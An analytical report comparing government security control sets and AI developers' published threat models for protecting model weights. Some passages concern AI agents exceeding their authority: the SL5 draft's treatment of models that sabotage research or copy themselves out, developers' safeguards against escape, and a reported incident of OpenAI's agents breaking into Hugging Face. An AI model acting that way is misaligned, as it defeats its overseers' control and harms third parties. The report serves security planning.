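The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers the general method and predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast from data, such as one a bank might use to flag suspicious payments. The predictive AI overlay is probably the least useful of the five for a company that sells language models.

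The overlay for AI developers could fill the tampering row and help with stolen weights. NIST (2025) wanted to map the catalogue's controls to two of its other publications, one on secure AI development and one on the misuse of powerful models, but the mapping was still pending in January 2026. The overlays for agents may help with a developer's own agents, but NIST is writing them for organizations that use agents, which may worry more about outsiders hijacking an agent than about the agent itself.

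Even when finished, the overlays would be voluntary at first. NIST says organizations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. FedRAMP or DoD would have to adopt an overlay before assessors could check compliance with it. None of the five planned uses addresses the home state.

In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name because a September 29 executive order directs agencies to use the new term. Developers may find the overlays under either name.

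#### The Security Level 5 draft

Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out requirements meant to stop an OC5 operation. The task force worked with security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. It wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, so a developer that already follows that catalogue can see what it would have to add.

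The draft's defense against foreign intelligence services is to put all development and training on a network with no connection to the outside. Systems that can read the weights sit in separate "weight enclaves", which run only code the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data slows theft of the weights even if every other control fails. For example, with a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder using the whole connection would need about 231 days to copy two terabytes of weights. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a limit.

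The draft also fills the gap on bribed staff. It requires dual authorization for operations on protected weights, and at least one of the two must hold the highest of five internal clearance levels. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the rooms that hold the equipment. The developer rescreens employees every 13 to 18 months, more often for those with more access, and staff fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire.

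Tampering is harder to defend against. Under the draft, outside data stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it for attacks, and people review whatever the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best detection methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". *AI Integrity* (2026) also proposes filling this row with voluntary standards developed by NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. The standards would set grades of protection against tampering, two of them matched to SL4 and SL5.

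The draft treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a form of insider threat. It has no measures specific to that threat yet, because many of the defences against states would also work against a model. The enclaves would keep an agent away from the weights, and experiments that a model writes would run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

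All this would be expensive and slow. Researchers couldn't write code interactively inside the enclaves, and training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible. Today's AI chips also lack some of the required security features, which manufacturers need years to design. The draft covers only measures that take this long to prepare, and later versions will build on DoD's IL6. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, its staff are building prototype data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies. No scheme requires developers to adopt the standard.

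Of the three efforts, only the draft does much to protect against the developer's own government. It defines its main attackers as the world's most cyber-capable institutions, wherever they are, and an American agency fits that description. Its escort rule also applies to anyone without the company's highest clearance, which would include most government visitors.

However, the draft may make developers more dependent on their own government. Private background checks can't draw on everything the state knows about a job applicant, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers to vet staff well enough. A developer that accepted this help would be safer from foreign recruitment, but its government could influence who works with the weights.

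#### Section 1513 and the bills after it

Section 1513 comes closer to protecting weights for their own sake than anything now in FedRAMP or CMMC. The text, which AGORA reproduces, covers AI systems that DoD acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying them. It explicitly includes weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the model. Under that wording, DoD could set rules for a training cluster that has never held a government document.

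The section also changes how DoD chooses the level of protection, which has to be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if somebody steals the AI or tampers with it. A harmless office chatbot that runs a frontier model could therefore need strong protection, although FedRAMP might grade the service Low. DoD must give priority to the most capable systems, and the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

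The framework must deal with theft, tampering, poisoned data and other supply chain risks. The act refers only to DoD's workforce when it discusses insiders. The framework could still require contractors to watch for disloyal engineers, but Congress did not mandate this. The list of risks doesn't mention the home state or AI agents that act without authorization. The drawbacks DoD must weigh include slower AI development, which gives companies an argument against the most disruptive measures.

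Congress set no deadline for the section 1513 framework, and DoD owed it only a progress update by June 16, 2026. By contrast, GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that DoD had 180 days to write the policy that section 1512 requires. No public framework appears to exist yet, and the contract rules that would make it binding have to come afterwards.

DoD may also have to wait for its own reforms. The act directs DoD to build the framework on existing schemes such as CMMC as far as it can, but DoD suspended CMMC's next phase a month after the update was due. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that this was partly because contractors had difficulty meeting the existing standards. Adding stricter rules for AI would be difficult while CMMC's rollout is paused. Crowell & Moring point out that even before the suspension,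 CMMC took years to go from an act of Congress to a requirement in contracts.

The defense bills for fiscal year 2027 contain at least one related provision. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a section that would change DFARS to prevent unauthorized disclosure of government data and its use in training commercial models. This would again protect the government's data but would not address the theft of model weights.

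A separate Senate bill comes closer to the attackers in the table. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October that it would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill, S. 5601, applies to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in DoD contracts for AI. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) sets out what these contractors would have to do:

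- describe how they vet staff, limit insider threats, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent the theft of or tampering with weights;
- report espionage, theft, sabotage and other serious incidents that affect the security of their models;
- submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days;
- notify DoD within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute risk to national security.

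The bill would require companies to disclose their defences, but its advice on insiders would be voluntary. DoD would learn which companies had two-person approval but could not require it under this law. The duty to report incidents is broad enough to cover an AI agent that broke into a model's storage, although the bill doesn't appear to mention agents. The bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October.

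S. 5601 would slightly increase the risk in the home-state rows, because it would give DoD a regularly updated account of how each large developer guards its weights, even if the two were in a dispute. The Vanguard USA, citing DefenseScoop, reports that DoD's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models was still going on in October.

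## Whether authorization has narrowed what developers defend against

None of the four control sets covers every attacker on an independent list, but a developer may have ignored the attackers left out before it had a government customer. Authorization narrows a developer's defences only if it changes something inside the company, such as where the security staff work or what the lawyers worry about.

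### How narrowing could happen

An approval takes staff time, and the staff may come from the team that protects the weights. Suppose 150 of the invented company's 3,000 employees work on security, 40 of them protect the weights, and a FedRAMP approval needs another 20 people to put the security indicators in place, collect evidence and answer reviewers. If the company takes those 20 from the weights team instead of hiring them, it halves that team, and some of them will never go back because the company has to keep producing evidence after approval.

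Staffing records from before and after an approval would show which of these happened, but developers publish very little of this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that 5.2% of employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the 5–10% the company had expected to need. It doesn't break that figure down between weight protection and customer audits. OpenAI credits its security and engineering teams with the FedRAMP work, but doesn't say how many people it took or what they would otherwise have done. Job postings could fill part of the gap, since a company that advertises separate posts for government compliance and weight protection is at least trying to staff both.

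Customers may also reward the certificate more than the defences behind it, because an agency's buyer can easily check whether a service has FedRAMP Moderate but would struggle to compare how well two developers would resist bribery. OpenAI's status table for government buyers suggests that approvals help sell the product, and it doesn't cover who might steal the models. Showing that authorization has narrowed OpenAI's defences would also require evidence that the company dropped or delayed a protection because no customer had asked about it. The immediate revenue may be too small to have that effect, since OpenAI offers agencies ChatGPT with no licence fee and half off eligible usage.

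The law gives companies a more lopsided incentive. A company can violate the False Claims Act through reckless disregard for the truth, and it can then owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Suppose the invented company affirms that everyone in its enclave uses multi-factor login, although its managers know that ten engineers don't. The government could sue, and an employee who reported the false statement could receive a share of what the government recovers, as the whistleblower in the MORSECORP case did.

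Suppose the company also has no defence against an engineer who takes a bribe to copy the weights. Its control set doesn't include two-person approval, so the company has never claimed to have it, and the False Claims Act doesn't apply. A company lawyer with the budget to fix only one of the two problems would fix the login.

The same law could discourage a company from describing its extra protections. If its security plan says that two people approve every copy of the weights, and staff then bypass the rule, the company has made a false statement that it didn't need to make. The government would have to show that the statement mattered to its decision to pay, which would be harder for an optional control. Still, the cautious choice is to use two-person approval and leave it out of the plan. An agency would then see fewer of the company's defences, though they would be just as strong, so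 a plan that omits a threat is poor evidence that the company ignores it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act changes these incentives a little. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and the state can fine them for false statements about whether they follow it. But a developer that leaves a type of attacker out of its framework hasn't made a false statement by doing so.

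Finally, the company could come to use the control set's language as its own. Engineers who spend a year sorting machines by whether they handle federal customer data may start to treat questions about model weights as out of scope, even when no assessor is present. If so, the control set's terms should gradually replace the company's own descriptions of attackers in its security documents. Published documents are a better test of this than of changes in staffing.

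### What developers say about attackers

OpenAI is the clearest comparison because it has its own FedRAMP approval, from April 2026, and published relevant documents a year before and a month after. A before-and-after comparison is harder for Google and Anthropic. Google's cloud business had federal approvals years before the company published its first AI safety framework in 2024. Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced in November 2024 that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude models in Palantir's IL6 environment, so Anthropic reached those customers through another company's environment.

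All three companies have safety frameworks that call for stronger protections for more dangerous models. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces an early version of Anthropic's framework, probably from October 2024, shortly before the Palantir announcement. Anthropic put that policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard into effect in May 2025. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed in February 2026.

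OpenAI's documents are its *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

These are public texts from only three companies, so they are better evidence of what developers promise than of what they do.

| Document | Attackers it addresses | Attackers it leaves out |
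|---|---|---|
| ETO AGORA's copy of Anthropic's policy, probably October 2024 | Non-state attackers, at ASL-3 | States, by implication |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, corporate spies, staff without access to the weights, states' untargeted attacks | States that specifically target the company, staff with access to the weights, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
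| Anthropic, February 2026 | At the highest capability threshold, people backed by top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Attackers bound by a shared safety regime |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "External and internal adversaries" | None stated |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Insiders, and unauthorized access in general | None stated |
| Google, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for models that people could misuse; stronger protection for models that speed up AI research | Protection scaled to state attackers, for models that help with cyberattacks |

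#### Anthropic

The 2025 standard explicitly excludes "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". The standard applies to models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying it expected its tests to confirm that such a model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. This reasoning covers weapons, but it doesn't address a state that wants a frontier model to speed up its own AI research or break into networks.

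Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders just as the standard took effect. Until May 14, 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and called the change a minor revision. It counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. If 300 researchers at a company could load the weights, the standard would not require the company to defend against any of them.

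This is the clearest example in these documents of a developer narrowing its stated threat model, and no government control set played a visible part. Anthropic would soon have had to meet a standard it had written for itself, and it may have reduced that standard to what it could deliver, or just clarified what it had always meant. If it did reduce the standard, that lends some support to the general argument for narrowing, because a company can shrink any promise it expects to be held to. FedRAMP and CMMC would then be only two of the possible causes.

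In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says its own policy also pushed it to develop better classifiers to block dangerous content. This fits the argument about staff time, which predicts that effort follows written requirements, but here the requirement came from the company's own view of the danger.

Anthropic's 2025 protections go further than the standard it promised to meet. Any employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. This should stop some of the insiders whom the standard leaves out of scope, and it goes beyond the government control sets. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it described as more experimental. These were among more than 100 new controls. The company says its security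 program draws on SP 800-53, but it chose the new controls after listing attackers, assets and six routes of attack, which is roughly the order NIST recommends.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy adds attackers that the 2025 standard left out. For AI that could replace or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 and restrictions that bind even the company's chief executive. Anthropic also calls specific lists of required controls "overly rigid" and would rather ask a developer to argue that its systems are safe and specify which attackers the argument covers. These positions suggest that Anthropic has not come to see security mainly as meeting a set of controls.

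Anthropic's commitment to defend against the longer list of attackers is weaker, because it presents these defences as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. Its own plan is to research defences against the best-resourced attackers and to keep logs of all critical development work. For the weapons risk that led to ASL-3, it promises only to maintain or improve the 2025 protections. For that risk, Anthropic may therefore still not be committing to stop a foreign intelligence service that targets the company.

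#### OpenAI

OpenAI cited government security frameworks long before it received government approval. In April 2025, it described its security practices as aligned with established frameworks such as SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, and the commercial standards ISO 27001 and SOC 2. In the same document, OpenAI called for "comprehensive" threat models that map how attackers could get access to a frontier model, but it didn't publish those threat models and described the attackers only as external or internal.

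The post-approval document doesn't mention FedRAMP or SP 800-53. OpenAI bases its security chapter on ISO standards and SOC 2, lists model weights first among its critical assets, and describes how it screens and monitors staff. It also makes a firmer commitment on approvals. In 2025, access to models "may require additional approvals", while the 2026 text lists approval by more than one person among the controls on unreleased weights. The continued prominence of weights and insiders suggests that approval hasn't narrowed OpenAI's public account of its defences.

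The comparison is imperfect because the two documents have different purposes. OpenAI (2026) published the newer one to explain how it meets California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document may omit FedRAMP only because regulators in California and Brussels don't ask about it.

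OpenAI's security chapter seems to borrow language from a rulebook, though probably not from FedRAMP. One of the chapter's headings is "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", and Google uses the same unusual phrase. The two competitors are unlikely to have invented it separately, and the most likely common source is the EU's code. This gives some support to the argument that rulebooks shape developers' language, although the borrowed phrase makes the companies more specific about protecting weights.

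OpenAI is vague about outside attackers even though it knows about the threat. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which OpenAI published in the month it received approval, warned about "increasingly sophisticated state-backed cyber activity". The company discusses foreign states as a danger to everyone's networks, but doesn't say which of them its own defences should be able to stop.

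#### Google DeepMind

Google's stated security requirements have become stricter. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced recommended security levels for dangerous capabilities in February of that year. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework set a new, higher level, "Security Level 2+", for models that people could misuse, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and exercises that imitate advanced persistent threats.

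Google accepts that states with large budgets might want to steal models that greatly help with cyberattacks. It still considers higher levels of security for these models "likely not warranted", because defenders could use AI too, society could adapt, and stronger security would slow innovation. Google doesn't cite its government approvals as a reason.

Google recommends the equivalent of SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but emphasizes that the whole field would have to adopt it. More generally, Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models at that weaker level. A race between developers could therefore lower Google's standard even if the company had no government customers.

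Google's framework borrows the goals in RAND's report but not the detailed measures, and it quotes RAND's warning that those measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". After years of selling approved services to the government, Google evidently knows that meeting a list of requirements is different from stopping an attacker.

### The home state was missing before authorization

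None of these documents names the developer's own government as a possible attacker. The ASL-3 standard already focused on non-state attackers in the policy that probably dates from October 2024, and OpenAI had only its two general categories a year before its FedRAMP approval in April 2026. OpenAI's published threat model had never included the home government, so the approval did not remove it.

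The timing argument is weaker if developers were already thinking about government sales. OpenAI mentioned FedRAMP in 2025, which suggests it saw agencies as potential customers. A company that hopes to sell to an agency has almost as much reason to avoid calling that agency an attacker as a company that already sells to it. Google's case can't test the argument because Google had government approvals before it had a framework.

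Another, simpler explanation is that the companies wrote these frameworks mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a stolen model. An American agency that copied the weights without permission would harm the developer and perhaps its users, but someone writing to prevent catastrophes wouldn't think of that kind of thief first.

Authorization could still help keep the home state off developers' lists of attackers. Once a developer sells to the government, its customers read its security documents, its staff may need clearances, and it may rely on official warnings about foreign spies. An engineer who proposes adding the FBI to the list then has to persuade colleagues who work with federal agencies every week. A draft that named the home state before somebody removed it would be good evidence for this, as would a former employee's account of such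 a discussion. A comparison with a similar developer that had never sought government business would also be useful, but the leading American companies all want that business.

Anthropic's open dispute with DoD provides a partial test, because in the summer of 2026 it gave the company a stronger reason than other developers had to name its own government as a threat. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, changed several capability thresholds but left its recommendations about who might steal weights unchanged. It still didn't name the US government as a potential thief. The company may have wanted to avoid making the dispute worse, or it may have seen a disagreement over contract terms as irrelevant to a policy about catastrophic risk.

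Anthropic's wording leaves some room for treating the US government as a potential attacker. "Top-tier states" includes the United States on a literal reading, and restrictions on the chief executive would make it harder for officials to get the weights by pressuring one person. But the policy also says that attackers under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", which seems to refer to rival developers. The policy doesn't make clear whether US agencies would count as bound by such a regime if the US government ran it.

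### Where authorization may have widened defences

The government's documents cover foreign state attackers more broadly than the developers' do in one respect. CMMC Level 3 addresses advanced persistent threats, while Anthropic put attackers of that class out of scope in 2025 and Google doesn't recommend state-level protection for models that help with cyberattacks. If either company applied Level 3 to its training cluster, it would go beyond its own framework by preparing for these attackers. CMMC doesn't require Level 3 for a cluster that never holds CUI.

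Authorization could also improve security where the basics are weak. Suppose the invented company had let administrators of its company-wide login system sign in with only a password. FedRAMP would require it to fix this for the government service, and the research network would benefit because it uses the same logins. The 2019 audit of defense contractors suggests that such basic failures are common enough for a checklist to help. It is harder to say whether this has happened at a leading AI developer. Anthropic added its 100 controls because of its own policy, and OpenAI hasn't published a list of what it had to fix before its approval.

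In other respects, the developers list more threats than the control sets do. Anthropic and Google plan for insiders and outsiders who want the model weights. All three companies also treat their own models as a possible danger. OpenAI has separate safeguards against a model that tries to escape human control, Google wants its security to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems, and Anthropic plans to monitor AI systems as well as people for suspicious behaviour.

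Developers may also plan for attackers that they don't discuss in public. A company that announces it can't stop a particular intelligence service identifies itself to that service as a vulnerable target. Anthropic says it withholds details of the weapons threats that worry it most, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them, and it could have similar reasons not to discuss spies. An attacker's absence from a public threat model therefore doesn't prove neglect, though this isn't evidence that a better, secret one exists.

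### Other pressures on developers' security

OpenAI's biggest publicly announced security change after its approval was a response to the abilities of its own models. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. During Astra's development, OpenAI had begun to isolate its test environments, restrict network access, and strengthen the encryption and protection of model weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

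No agency was using Astra yet, so most of these measures probably applied outside the boundary of the government service. So a little over three months after its approval, OpenAI was still paying for security that FedRAMP didn't require. This is the best public evidence against a strong form of the claim that authorization has narrowed what developers defend against. It doesn't rule out the milder claim that OpenAI would have strengthened those systems earlier if its engineers hadn't spent the winter collecting evidence for reviewers.

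The August changes also make later comparisons harder. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The announcement followed a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, though OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to it. If the rewritten framework names more or fewer attackers than the 2025 version, nobody outside the company will be able to tell how much FedRAMP contributed to the change.

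Comparing two groups of systems inside one company would be more informative. An outside auditor could count the people protecting the government servers and those protecting the master copy of the weights, six months before an approval and again a year after it. New laws and more capable models would affect both groups, so if the master copy's team shrank while the government servers' team grew, authorization would be a plausible cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they use independent assessors, so they could commission this count and publish the totals without revealing how either group of systems works.
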